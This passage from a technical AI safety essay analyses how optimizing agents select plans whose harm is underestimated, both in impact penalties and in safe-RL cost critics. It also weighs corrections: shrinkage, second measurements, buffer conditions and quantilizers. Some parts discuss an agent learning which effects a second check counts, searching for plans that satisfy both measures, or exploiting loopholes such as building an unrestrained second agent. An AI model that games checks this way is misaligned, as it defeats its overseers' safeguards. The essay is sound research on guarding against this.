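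But capability can also reduce error. The two columns show that cutting the log error from 5 to 3 more than makes up for a hundredfold increase in the number of plans. Arbital distinguishes errors in an agent's estimate of its formal target from errors in the target itself. A smarter agent predicts better, so it should gradually remove errors of estimation. But if the definition of impact leaves something out, better predictions won't fix the omission, and a wider search gives the agent more chances to find plans that exploit it. Greater capability could therefore make an agent safer or more dangerous, depending on whether its main problem is poor prediction or a bad definition of impact.

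*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't find out in advance how much optimization will turn a proxy against its purpose, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. The table shows why that amount is hard to predict for impact measures. The result depends on how much the readings vary for hazardous plans, which designers are least able to try out.

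### When rewarding plans are the worst measured

Rewards have been equal or independent of error in these calculations, but real plans might earn more because they do something unusual, which also makes them harder to measure. In the earlier log-normal model with 1,000 plans, let r be the correlation between log reward and log underestimate. The first useful plan then looks like this:

| Correlation r | Underestimate | True impact |
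|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.1-fold | 9.9 times below typical |
| 0 | 6.5-fold | 6.5 times below typical |
| 0.5 | 11-fold | 5.1 times below typical |
| 0.9 | 17-fold | 4.4 times below typical |

A strong correlation makes the reading much less reliable, but the plan still does less damage than most. In this model, reward and error are unrelated to true impact, so selection still favors less damaging plans.

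The danger is greater if larger interventions earn more reward and measured impact rises too slowly with their size. When the logarithms of reward, true impact and measured impact are jointly normal, the first useful plan is more disruptive than typical whenever reward rises faster with true impact than measured impact does. For example, suppose that a tenfold increase in true impact doubles the reward on average. The penalty favors gentle plans if measured impact also rises tenfold, but it favors disruptive ones if measured impact rises by less than a factor of two, even though more damaging plans still tend to have higher measured impact.

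The consequences are large when plans range from trivial to drastic. Suppose log true impact has a standard deviation of 3, and log reward and log error each have a further independent variance of 1. If measured impact rises in proportion to true impact, the first useful plan out of 1,000 would typically be about 3,200 times less disruptive than the median plan. If measured impact doesn't respond to true impact at all, the first useful plan would typically be about 190 times more disruptive than the median.

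## Underestimated safety costs in reinforcement learning experiments

All of these calculations use invented plans and errors. The closest real measurements come from constrained reinforcement learning, where agents also trade reward against estimated harm, and researchers can run the resulting policies to measure the actual harm.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The constrained version adds a safety cost, such as one point for each moment a simulated robot spends in a hazard zone, and a limit d on the total. The agent tries to maximize

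Q_r − λ(Q_c − d),

where Q_r is its expected future reward and Q_c its expected future cost. Because λd is the same for every action, this is the objective u − λM with estimated cost in place of measured impact. However, the training algorithm sets λ itself, raising it when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowering it when the estimate is below.

### Why the estimates come out too low

The agent gets its estimate of Q_c from a cost critic, a neural network that predicts the total future cost of taking an action in a given state. Suppose each prediction Q̂_c is noisy but right on average. The lowest prediction can't be higher than the prediction for the action that is truly cheapest, and that prediction averages out to the action's true cost. It follows that

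E[min Q̂_c] ≤ min Q_c,

where each minimum is over the available actions. This is the optimizer's curse again, and an agent under a heavy penalty comes close to minimizing predicted cost. Researchers had long studied the mirror image, in which agents overestimate the reward of the actions they choose.

The bias then spreads to earlier steps, because the algorithm moves each of the critic's predictions toward the immediate cost plus the critic's prediction for the next step. If the later prediction is too low, the earlier one becomes too low as well, and choosing among actions at the earlier step lowers it further.

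Suppose this choice lowers the reading by only 0.01 at every state, and the critic discounts future costs by 1% per step. At the start of a long episode, the total shortfall approaches 0.01 + 0.0099 + 0.0098 + … = 1. Discounting also shrinks the cost limit. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes about 2.5 under the formula used in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026). The estimate would therefore miss cost equal to 40% of the limit. This idealized case assumes fresh errors at every state and no experience to correct them.

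Underestimation can also move the penalty weight, λ, in the wrong direction. If the limit is 10, the true cost is 12 and the critic predicts 9, the algorithm lowers λ when it should raise it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly. A cost critic's estimates must also be accurate, because the algorithm compares them with a fixed limit.

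### The first clear demonstration

Wu and colleagues seem to have been the first to demonstrate this bias clearly. They studied SAC-Lag, which combines a standard learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, with an automatically adjusted penalty weight. SAC-Lag is off-policy, meaning it learns from stored experience, much of it collected by earlier versions of the agent. This reduces the data it needs but makes the critic less accurate, because the current agent behaves differently from the earlier ones.

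On two example tasks, the researchers ran the current agent for 100 test episodes at points during training and took the average discounted cost as the true value. The critic's predictions were well below that value, and the agent did a poor job of staying within the cost limit. Their wider tests included robots that had to reach targets without hitting obstacles, and running robots that had to go no faster than half the speed an unrestricted agent had reached.

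To correct the bias, they trained several cost critics on the same data from different random starting points. They then replaced the single prediction with

mean of the predictions + k × their standard deviation.

If four critics predict costs of 4, 6, 8 and 10, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. Adding k standard deviations to the mean gives the agent a cost estimate of 8.1 when k = 0.5 and 11.5 when k = 2. The predictions tend to differ most where the critics have little data, so the estimate rises more for actions with uncertain costs.

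With k = 2, the estimate rose above the true cost and the agent kept to the limit better. Violations were much more common with k = 0, and on two of the harder navigation tasks the agent never learned to satisfy the limit. But a large k reduced reward, because the agent avoided some behavior that was within the limit.

Wu and colleagues therefore used k = 0.5 on nearly every task and added a second correction, which raises the effective penalty weight as soon as the estimate exceeds the limit and lowers it once the estimate falls back below. This steadied the agent's behavior, so it collected more data about the same situations and the critics' estimates converged. The safety margin then shrank even though k stayed the same. They call the full method CAL.

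They also used CAL to set bids for 47,244 advertisers on a real platform. The constraint was each advertiser's target return, and the policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other algorithms, and it brought in more than twice the payments of the next best. So greater safety doesn't always reduce reward, although this test compared whole algorithms and didn't isolate the effect of the safety margin.

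In one navigation task where costs were rare, the corrected estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, even with the margin. When the training data contain no examples of a hazard, the critics can all estimate its cost as zero.

### Is off-policy learning to blame?

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same bias in two algorithms that learn from fresh experience, so stale data can't be the whole explanation. CPO limits how far each update can change the agent's behavior, and PID Lagrangian adjusts the penalty weight with a control rule designed to prevent overshooting. They estimated each true cost from 1,000 episodes, and both algorithms' critics consistently predicted costs that were too low across several environments.

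The paper's method, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent has incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a similar state, MICE adds an extra cost based on how closely that state resembles the ten nearest stored examples. It raises the extra cost when the critic's predictions fall below the costs in recent runs and lowers it when they are too high. The critic's bias moved close to zero, and on four running tasks the agent stayed within its cost limit of 25 throughout training.

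Any extra penalty might reduce violations, even if it doesn't correct a bias. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Adding the same amount everywhere gives the agent no information about which predictions are too low.

They also trained two critics and used the higher prediction. This reduced the underestimate but didn't remove it. They attribute what remained to correlation between the critics' errors.

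### Too much caution

Correcting for underestimated costs can leave an agent unable to do its task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a maze with two routes and a cost limit of 5. The long route always costs 4. The short route usually costs 2, but it costs 20 in the 15% of episodes when a guard is present. Its average cost of 4.7 is under the limit, so SAC-Lag, which constrains only the average cost, always took the short route.

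WCSAC, a risk-averse algorithm that judges actions by their worst outcomes, should have taken the long route. It learned to do so in only 60% of training runs, and in only 30% when the guard appeared a tenth of the time. In the other runs it took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the safety cost of the long route and didn't explore enough to correct the estimate.

The ORAC method keeps WCSAC's cautious estimate of safety cost for training the agent's main policy but explores with a more optimistic one, which subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation instead of adding it. The agent therefore tries actions whose safety cost might be lower than estimated, and the critics learn from the results. ORAC found the long route in 100% and 80% of runs.

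On two navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, SAC-Lag had average costs of 15.5 and 19.7. ORAC reduced these to 4.9 and 5.4 with only 3% to 5% less reward. ORAC gave up much more reward when agents had to manage a building's heating and electricity through power cuts. SAC-Lag had a cost of 773, above the limit of 720, and a reward of −606. ORAC met the limit with a cost of 630, but its reward was −1,299. Part of this lost reward comes from ORAC guarding against bad luck as well as estimation error. McCarthy and colleagues didn't measure the critics' bias, so their results don't show how much of SAC-Lag's excess cost came from underestimation.

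### Measurements from 2026

Li and colleagues compared the cost critics of several off-policy algorithms on five navigation tasks, with ten training runs for each. Their method, COX-Q, pools predictions from five critics that each estimate a range of possible costs. It also restricts exploration when the predicted cost is near or above the limit. By the end of training, the bias in COX-Q's cost estimates had shrunk to about zero, while the other algorithms, including CAL and ORAC, were either too cautious or unstable.

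Even COX-Q underestimated costs early in training, and the agent exceeded the limit then in both training and tests. Changing how the agent explored made little difference on these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is "the major bottleneck" when costs are rare.

They also trained agents to drive in three simulated traffic scenarios and tested each agent 2,000 times per scenario. The table shows totals across scenarios. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road, and a timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within a minute.

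| Algorithm | Collisions in tests | Timeouts in tests | Unsafe events during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC (modified) | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had less than half as many collisions as SAC-Lag and almost no timeouts. Each algorithm had only one training run per scenario, and the comparison doesn't include the critics' bias. The last column shows that every agent had thousands of simulated accidents while learning what was dangerous.

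Another method corrects all of the critic's predictions by the same amount. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) calculate this amount by subtracting the average cost in recent runs from the critic's average prediction. They assume that the error hardly varies between actions. The correction can remove an error that all actions share, but not the differences in error that cause the optimizer's curse.

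When the critic predicts that an action will exceed the limit, SGPC samples nearby actions and trains the agent toward one with a lower predicted cost. Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 1,024 had no consistent effect on true cost, although a larger search might be expected to favor larger underestimates. The critic's errors are probably mostly the same for nearby actions, and the search gains nothing from lowering a prediction that is already within the limit.

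In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SAC-Lag's average cost exceeded its limit of 25 on four of eight tasks, by less than 10% on three of those four. SGPC stayed under the limit on all eight and earned more reward than SAC-Lag on five. A simple cost critic therefore does not always lead to severe violations, which depend on the task and the training settings.

The three groups that measured the bias show it in graphs but do not tabulate its size. Their evidence for its direction is strong, since it appeared in several algorithms and environments. They provide less evidence that selection is the main cause. A new critic may predict low costs because it has seen few accidents, and a critic trained on old data can be wrong even about actions chosen at random. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the critic's error on the agent's chosen actions with its error on random actions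 in the same states. The portfolio studies made this kind of comparison, but none of these reinforcement learning experiments did.

### How far the parallel goes

In these experiments, the costs are defined correctly and only the predictions are wrong. The simulator reports every collision, so more experience brings the critic's predictions closer to the true costs. More experience wouldn't correct a mistake in how the costs are defined. Gao and colleagues note that real costs may be noisier than the simulator's.

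While designing the costs for a driving task, Li and colleagues gave collisions a higher cost than lesser violations. The car learned to drive off the road, which carried a smaller penalty, instead of learning to avoid collisions. A better critic would not have changed this, so they gave all unsafe events the same cost.

Another difference is that these experiments adjust the penalty weight λ automatically. Designers who lower λ by hand can stop when they see useful behavior, even if every reading is ten times too low. An algorithm that compares the same readings with a fixed limit will set λ too low. Some of the violations in these experiments may therefore come from errors that would do no harm under gradual lowering. The automatic weight can also rise again after falling. Liu and colleagues describe how it falls once the agent is within the limit, which lets the agent exceed the limit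 again in pursuit of reward, and the weight then rises.

The agent also encounters the same situations many times during training. If it tries an action because the predicted cost is too low, it incurs the true cost, and the critic learns from the mistake. Gao and colleagues prove that their cost estimates converge to the true values, but the proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Designers can't rely on this kind of correction for the first useful plan if its side effects are irreversible. An underestimate that would disappear after a million steps of training could still be present when they first let the agent act.

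Attainable utility preservation is the proposed side-effect measure most similar to a cost critic, because in larger environments the agent has to learn how much auxiliary reward it could collect. But its penalty is the absolute difference between two such estimates, so any bias they share cancels out, while the remaining noise raises the average penalty. An action with no real effect still gets a positive penalty if the two estimates disagree. Choosing actions with low penalties has the opposite effect, because it favors actions whose penalties are underestimated. The cost-critic experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

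### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have lowered a side-effect penalty step by step while recording both measured and true impact at each step. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues scored side effects at several penalty weights, but the comparison would also require the measured impact of the agent's behavior at each weight.

The nearest equivalent in constrained reinforcement learning comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained agents under three cost limits. These were SAC-Lag's average true costs on four tasks:

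| Cost limit | Ant robot | Hopping robot | Walking robot | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 32.7 | 10.4 | 5.1 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 22.6 | 23.4 | 11.7 |
| 25 | 22.1 | 17.1 | 27.1 | 21.3 |

On three tasks, a looser limit led to higher true costs, as expected. The hopping robot did worst under the strictest limit, but its results varied so much that this may be chance. The table can't answer the question about selection, because it doesn't include the critic's predictions and each limit required separate training.

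A direct test could use a grid small enough for a computer to list every plan and calculate its true impact. Researchers would give each plan a measured impact with a known amount of error. They would start with λ high enough to keep the agent inactive, then lower it by perhaps 5% at a time, letting the agent choose its best plan at each step. They would record each new plan's measured impact before the agent carried it out, then let the environment run long enough to reveal delayed effects.

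The experiments would need two comparisons at every step. Comparing measured and true impact for randomly chosen plans would show whether the measure underestimates impact in general. Comparing the agent's chosen plan with the one it would have chosen using true impact would show how much harm the errors caused. Experimenters would have to repeat the procedure with new errors, different numbers of plans, and errors shared by similar plans. A further version could use a measure that completely ignores one kind of object, to separate the effects of a bad definition of impact from those of noisy estimation.

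With 1,000 plans and log-normal errors like those described earlier, 20 repetitions would probably be enough to detect the effect, because the measure would underestimate the impact of nearly every first useful plan. If it underestimated these plans no more than random plans, that would be evidence against the selection argument, at least for that measure and environment. A learned measure would be a harder test, since it could improve as λ fell. Researchers could run the experiment once with learning off while λ falls and once with it on, to find out whether experience corrects the readings before the agent reaches a harmful plan.

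## Ways to correct for the underestimation

Designers can guard against underestimates without waiting for such an experiment. They can adjust every impact estimate before the agent chooses a plan, measure the chosen plan's impact again, require a wide gap between reasonable and catastrophic plans, or make the agent search less thoroughly.

### Pulling readings toward a prior

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* sets out the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed, which is to combine each estimate with a prior, a belief about the true value formed before seeing the estimate. Suppose the designers believe that useful plans have an average true impact of μ. They replace each reading M with

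αM + (1 − α)μ, where α = var(T)/(var(T) + var(e))

and e is the measurement error. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If true impacts have a standard deviation of 4 and errors have a standard deviation of 2, α is 16/20, or 0.8, and a reading 5 below average becomes 4 below average.

When T and e are normal and the prior is right, the adjusted reading is the plan's expected true impact, even if the agent picked the plan for its low reading. In the earlier normal model with equal variances, α is 0.5, so the adjustment halves the reading's distance from the average. At λ = 10, the winning plan's measured impact was 4.57 below average, and its true impact was about half that, 2.29 below average.

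The agent may still make much the same choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse lies in the estimate, not in the decision. If α is the same for every useful plan, the adjusted score is

u − λ(αM + (1 − α)μ) = u − (λα)M − λ(1 − α)μ.

The last term is the same for every useful plan, so these plans rank exactly as they would with a penalty weight of λα and no adjustment. Inaction has a known impact of zero and needs no adjustment, so the last term is a fixed penalty for acting at all.

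A fixed charge favors larger plans, as the news of an AI's actions did in an earlier example. The table applies shrinkage to the five-plan example, with μ = 10, and shows the value of λ at which each plan starts to beat inaction.

| α | A | B | C | D | First useful plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shrinkage) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.12 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.18 | C |
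| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.69 | D |

No value of α puts A first, because A and B have similar readings and B has more reward. When α is 0.05, the measure carries almost no information, and every plan except D has an expected impact close to 10, while D's is 14.5. The agent then chooses D, the most disruptive plan.

If errors multiply the true impact instead of adding to it, designers would shrink the logarithms of the readings, which changes the order of the plans even when all are equally hard to measure. In the earlier log-normal model with 1,000 plans, the first useful plan would then have about 14 times the typical reward, up from 6.5 times without shrinking. Its true impact would be 3.8 times below typical instead of 6.5 times below. The adjusted reading is accurate and the agent gets more reward per unit of true impact, but the plan does more damage than the one chosen without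 shrinking.

### When some plans are harder to measure

Shrinkage helps more when some estimates are more reliable than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins labeled with estimates of their contents. One estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine could be off by as much as 19, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes all contain 45 coins, so that is what someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets. Because 60 is the highest of nine noisy estimates, it is weaker evidence than the exact 50.

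In the five-plan example, suppose the designers know that plans like B are hard to measure, so they use α = 0.5 for B and 0.95 for the others, again with μ = 10. B's adjusted reading rises to 5.6, while A's is 1.45 and C's is 4.3. As they lower λ, A is now selected first, at λ = 1.38, and C replaces it at 1.05. B is never selected. The designers only need to know that readings for plans like B are less reliable, not that B's actual impact is 12.

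Designers may not know which plans are unreliable, though. In the earlier example with 1,000 ordinary plans and ten hazardous ones, a designer who knew those numbers and the size of the errors could still calculate the expected impact for any reading. The expected impact is lowest, at about 1.5 times the ordinary median, when the reading is about 40% of that median. When the reading is 1/55 of the median, about one plan in ten is hazardous, and the expected impact is about 120 times the median. The correct adjustment therefore steers the agent away from extremely low readings. A designer who didn't know that hazardous plans existed would adjust that 1/55 reading only slightly toward the median, and would expect the plan's impact to be less than 1/20 of the median.

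Shrinkage can also do harm when plans that are hard to measure tend to differ in true impact from plans that are easier to measure. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied this problem using estimates of economic mobility (how well children from low-income families do later in life) for Census tracts, which are small areas of the United States. Standard shrinkage assumes that precision and mobility are unrelated, but tracts with many low-income households have more precise estimates and tend to have lower mobility. For several of the 15 measures of mobility, picking tracts by the shrunken estimates gave lower average mobility than picking them by the raw estimates.

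Chen's alternative lets the prior's mean and spread depend on how precise each estimate is. The tracts selected this way had higher mobility than those selected with standard shrinkage, and for six measures this gain was larger than the gain from standard shrinkage over random selection. For impact, the equivalent mistake would be to use one prior for all plans when the hardest ones to measure are also the most damaging. If a hazardous plan has an impact reading of 1 and α = 0.2, a shared prior mean of 10 raises the estimate to 8.2, whereas a prior mean of 1,000 for that kind of plan would raise it to about 800.

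This requires designers to know a lot about untried plans. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusted estimates are just new estimates, and may at worst hide old mistakes. A cruder option, used in the cost-critic experiments, is to raise each estimate according to how much several critics' estimates differ, but those estimates can be similar and still wrong.

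### Measuring the chosen plan again

Designers can also measure the chosen plan's impact again by a different method, instead of adjusting the original readings. If the second measure is unbiased and its errors are independent of the first measure's, its reading for the chosen plan will be right on average. The agent chose the plan without using that reading, so the selection did not favor plans that the second measure underestimates.

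Suppose the second measure's errors have a standard deviation of 2, and designers reject any plan it measures above 5. Plan B has a true impact of 12, so it would pass only about once in 4,000 tries. Plan A has a true impact of 1 and would fail about 2% of the time. With B rejected, the agent chooses A at λ = 2, which is the plan the designers wanted. They should judge B by the second reading alone, because averaging it with the first would typically give 6.6, which brings back half of the underestimate.

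This check weakens if the agent keeps proposing plans until one passes. Suppose nine out of ten proposals are harmful, harmful plans pass 2% of the time and safe plans pass 95% of the time. If the designers check one proposal and stop, there is a 1.8% chance that the agent carries out a harmful plan. If they keep checking new proposals until one passes, it takes about nine tries on average, and the plan that passes is harmful 16% of the time. If 99% of proposals are harmful, the plan that passes is harmful 68% of the time. Repeated checking uses the second measure to select plans, so the plan that passes may be one whose impact that measure also underestimates.

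Designers could limit the number of proposals or take a third measurement of whichever plan passes. They could also treat a series of rejections as evidence that the first measure has a serious fault, and repair it before continuing.

### Errors that both measures share

A second measurement can't reveal an effect that both measures miss. If neither counts the effect that makes B harmful, B will score about 1.2 both times. Bastani and colleagues, who warned against judging a policy with the model that chose it, show that a second model doesn't always solve the problem, even when researchers use separate data to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Only four of the 53 papers they criticized had taken that precaution.

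In one example, a decision-maker sets a treatment at some level between 0 and 1. The benefit rises steadily until the level reaches 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. A straight line fits this pattern closely at almost every level, but it wrongly predicts the greatest benefit at 1. Fitting a second line to fresh data gives almost the same line and the same false prediction, and with unlimited data the two lines are identical.

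They also tested second opinions in their refugee simulation, where every predicted gain was false. For each type of model, they trained 250 new versions on resampled data and used them to evaluate the original model's assignments. The new versions of a penalized regression were at least as overoptimistic as the original. With a model based on boosted decision trees, the false gain shrank but was still large. A third type removed most of the false gain, though it had large errors in other versions of the simulation.

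An unbiased check that used no model counted only refugees whose actual city matched the proposed one and weighted them according to how likely that match had been. But the simulation had 43 cities and 1,000 refugees in each test, so if the cities were equally large, only about 23 refugees would match. The results varied too much to be useful. Bastani and colleagues think this problem is worst with a moderate amount of data, which is enough to build a convincing model but not enough to check it.

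The equivalent for impact would be to check what happened when people carried out similar plans. An unusual plan has few precedents, and a small trial might miss effects that are delayed or appear only at full scale. A second measure that uses a different kind of evidence is still better than a retrained copy of the first. In the agent tests described earlier, adding a judge with different evidence greatly increased the number of harms found.

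### A buffer between reasonable and catastrophic plans

TurnTrout gives a condition under which the agent reaches a reasonable plan well before any catastrophe. It assumes that every task reward is between 0 and 1. M_cat is the lowest measured impact of any catastrophic plan. M_sat is the highest measured impact of any reasonable plan, excluding plans for which another plan has a higher reward and no more impact. The rewards of the remaining reasonable plans range from u_low to u_high.

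A catastrophe can't be optimal until λ falls below 1/M_cat, because its reward is at most 1. By the time λ has fallen to (u_high − u_low)/M_sat, the best reasonable plan beats every plan with a reward below u_low, since it offers at least u_high − u_low more reward for at most M_sat more impact. Dividing the second threshold by the first gives the condition

(M_cat/M_sat) × (u_high − u_low) ≥ 1 + b,

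where b is the buffer. In TurnTrout's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, and the reasonable plans' rewards span 0.3. This gives 10 × 0.3 = 3, so b is 2. If M_sat is 10 and M_cat is 100, a reasonable plan is optimal by λ = 0.03 and no catastrophe can be optimal until λ is below 0.01. Designers who lower λ by a few percent at a time would have plenty of room to stop.

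If the measure understates one catastrophe's impact fourfold, M_cat falls from 100 to 25 and the ratio falls to 2.5. The product is then 0.75, and the guarantee no longer holds because the product is below 1. TurnTrout also gives a tighter version of the condition that uses the lowest reasonable reward. If that reward is 0.4, the tighter version gives 4.5 instead of 3 at the original ratio, but it also gives 0.75 at a ratio of 2.5.

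Without the guarantee, the catastrophe may or may not come first, depending on the rewards of the reasonable plans. Suppose those rewards run from 0 to 0.3, and the best plan has a measured impact of 10. That plan beats inaction once λ falls below 0.03, but a catastrophe with a reward of 1 and a measured impact of 25 does so below 0.04, so the agent chooses the catastrophe first. If the rewards run from 0.4 to 0.7 instead, the best reasonable plan beats inaction below 0.07, and the agent chooses it before the catastrophe.

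An important strength of the condition is that designers don't need to know how overvalued catastrophic plans are. The formula already allows a catastrophe to have the maximum reward, so a badly specified task reward can't break the guarantee. Errors in measuring impact can, because the formula depends on the lowest impact reading among all catastrophes. If 1,000 catastrophic plans have the same true impact and two-thirds of their readings are within a factor of 1.6 of the truth, the lowest reading will typically be about five times too low. The true ratio would then have to be about 50 to get a measured ratio of 10. If two-thirds of the readings were only within a factor of 148, as for the hazardous plans in the earlier example, the lowest would typically be about 11 million times too low.

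TurnTrout acknowledges that estimating this ratio would involve informal reasoning, but argues that the reasoning would at least be about the right quantity. That seems correct, and designers can use the condition to work out how much error they can tolerate. For example, a product of 3 allows an underestimate of just under threefold.

### Searching less thoroughly

All three corrections so far leave the agent looking for the best-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed weakening the search instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Taylor's agent, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, which could be based on how likely a person is to take each one. It then ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the best fraction q.

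With q = 0.1, the agent draws from the top tenth of the base distribution, so no plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was. If harm can't be negative, expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the agent drew from the whole base distribution. In general, the limit is 1/q times that level. It holds however inaccurate the measure is for any plan, because the proof doesn't use the scores.

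The table applies this to the example with 1,000 ordinary plans and ten hazardous ones. All plans have the same reward and the same probability under the base distribution, and the readings for the hazardous plans have the largest errors.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a hazardous plan | True impact of a typical ordinary choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reading | 16% | 18 times below the median |
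| Random plan from the lowest 1% of readings | 2.7% | 11 times below |
| Random plan from the lowest 10% of readings | 0.5% | 4.8 times below |
| Random plan | 1% | at the median |

The limits are 99% for q = 0.01 and 9.9% for q = 0.1. The actual risks are much lower because the limits allow for the worst possible errors. Drawing from the lowest 10% is safer than drawing from all the plans, since the readings contain some information. The risks stay about the same as the number of plans grows. With 100,000 ordinary plans and 1,000 hazardous ones, an agent that takes the lowest reading almost always gets a hazardous plan, but a quantilizer's risk is still 2.7% for q = 0.01 and 0.5% for q = 0.1.

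The guarantee depends on ordinary plans having little expected harm. The post *when to use quantilization* justifies this assumption by arguing that people may leave some failures out of a reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If ordinary behavior has an expected hidden loss of k, a quantilizer's expected loss is at most k/q. The post explains that no other strategy can guarantee a smaller loss for the same reward, because any strategy that favors one action more heavily could be wrong about that action. An agent that maximizes a mixture of reward and a penalty has no such limit on its loss, since it usually settles on a single action.

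The best value of q depends on what the reward leaves out. If hidden losses can't exceed a known amount, picking the highest-scoring plan may be better. If the reward leaves out both unlimited losses and unlimited benefits, imitating the base distribution is the only approach with a guarantee. Choosing q therefore requires judging which case applies to the task.

Gradually lowering the penalty also works less well with quantilizers, because even a heavy penalty may not keep them idle. If inaction makes up only 0.1% of the base distribution and q is 1%, inaction is only a tenth of the top 1% that the quantilizer samples from, so the quantilizer would act nine times out of ten at any penalty weight. Designers who want it to start idle would have to make inaction common in the base distribution or treat inaction as a special case.

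MIRI mentions that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent draws from the top tenth at each of six steps, a harmful sequence can become up to a million times more likely. If the agent instead draws one complete plan from the top tenth, the limit stays at ten times, but the agent then needs a realistic distribution over complete plans.

The main objection to making agents optimize less strongly is that they would perform worse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the loss would be significant, because the limit restricts all of an agent's planning, and would probably outweigh the benefit. A quantilizer is also unlikely to choose a plan that almost nobody would try. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, an agent drawing from the top 1% has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it.

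*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is more favorable to limiting an agent's capability. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective based only on outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Random behavior is safe under the same conditions, because doing great damage takes competence. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over. The paper also proves that the right limit on capability avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, but that limit is difficult to find in practice.

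### Whether selection defeats the corrections

In Arbital's entry on Goodhart's curse, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a wide search will also find errors in whatever designers add to fix the original errors. Smith and Winkler's remedy assumes that the prior and the variance estimates are right. If either has a large flaw, a search over enough options is likely to find it. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to penalties for uncertainty and to definitions of conservative or mild optimization.

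This objection is strong against shrinkage, because the agent maximizes a score that includes the adjusted readings. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary plans and 100 hazardous ones. Without a correction, the top-ranked plan is hazardous 81% of the time. If designers correctly mark 90 of the hazardous plans as unreliable, shrinkage makes those 90 very unlikely to rank first. The other ten look as reliable as ordinary plans, and one of them still ranks first 16% of the time. With ten times as many plans of each kind and the same rate of mistakes, the risk rises to 70%. Shrinkage helps at any given search size, but a larger search can undo the benefit.

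Yudkowsky also points out that learning can remove this protection without correcting a bad definition of impact. A system that has learned little may avoid a strange plan because it is unsure how the definition applies, but once it is sure, α approaches 1 and the readings barely shrink. Designers could require so much caution that this never happens, but then the agent might never act. If they then made exceptions for cases that seem safe, the search would find plans that exploit mistakes in those exceptions.

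The objection is much weaker when a single plan is measured a second time. If the agent never sees the second measure and can submit only one plan, its search can't exploit that measure's independent errors. It regains some ability to exploit them each time it replaces a rejected plan, and more if it can predict how the check works. If it knows which effects the second measure counts, it could search for plans that satisfy both measures, and the check would then act as another part of the score.

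For the buffer condition, the objection applies to impact but not to reward. Overestimating a catastrophe's reward can't break the guarantee, because the condition already assumes the maximum reward. But a single catastrophe with a low enough measured impact can break it, and a wider search is more likely to include one.

Quantilizers are the most reliable of these corrections because their guarantee doesn't depend on accurate scores. Yudkowsky agrees that mild optimization could prevent some of these failures if it works most of the time, but warns that an imperfect definition of it may leave a loophole that allows a lot of optimization. One possible loophole is a plan to build a second agent that maximizes without restraint. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would rarely choose such a plan if the base distribution gives plans of that kind a low probability.

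The base distribution can also be wrong, especially if designers learn it from limited records of human behavior, but the effect of the error is bounded. If it makes a harmful plan ten times as likely as it is among real people, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose that plan up to 100 times as often as people do, instead of up to ten times, while an agent that maximizes its score could choose it every time.
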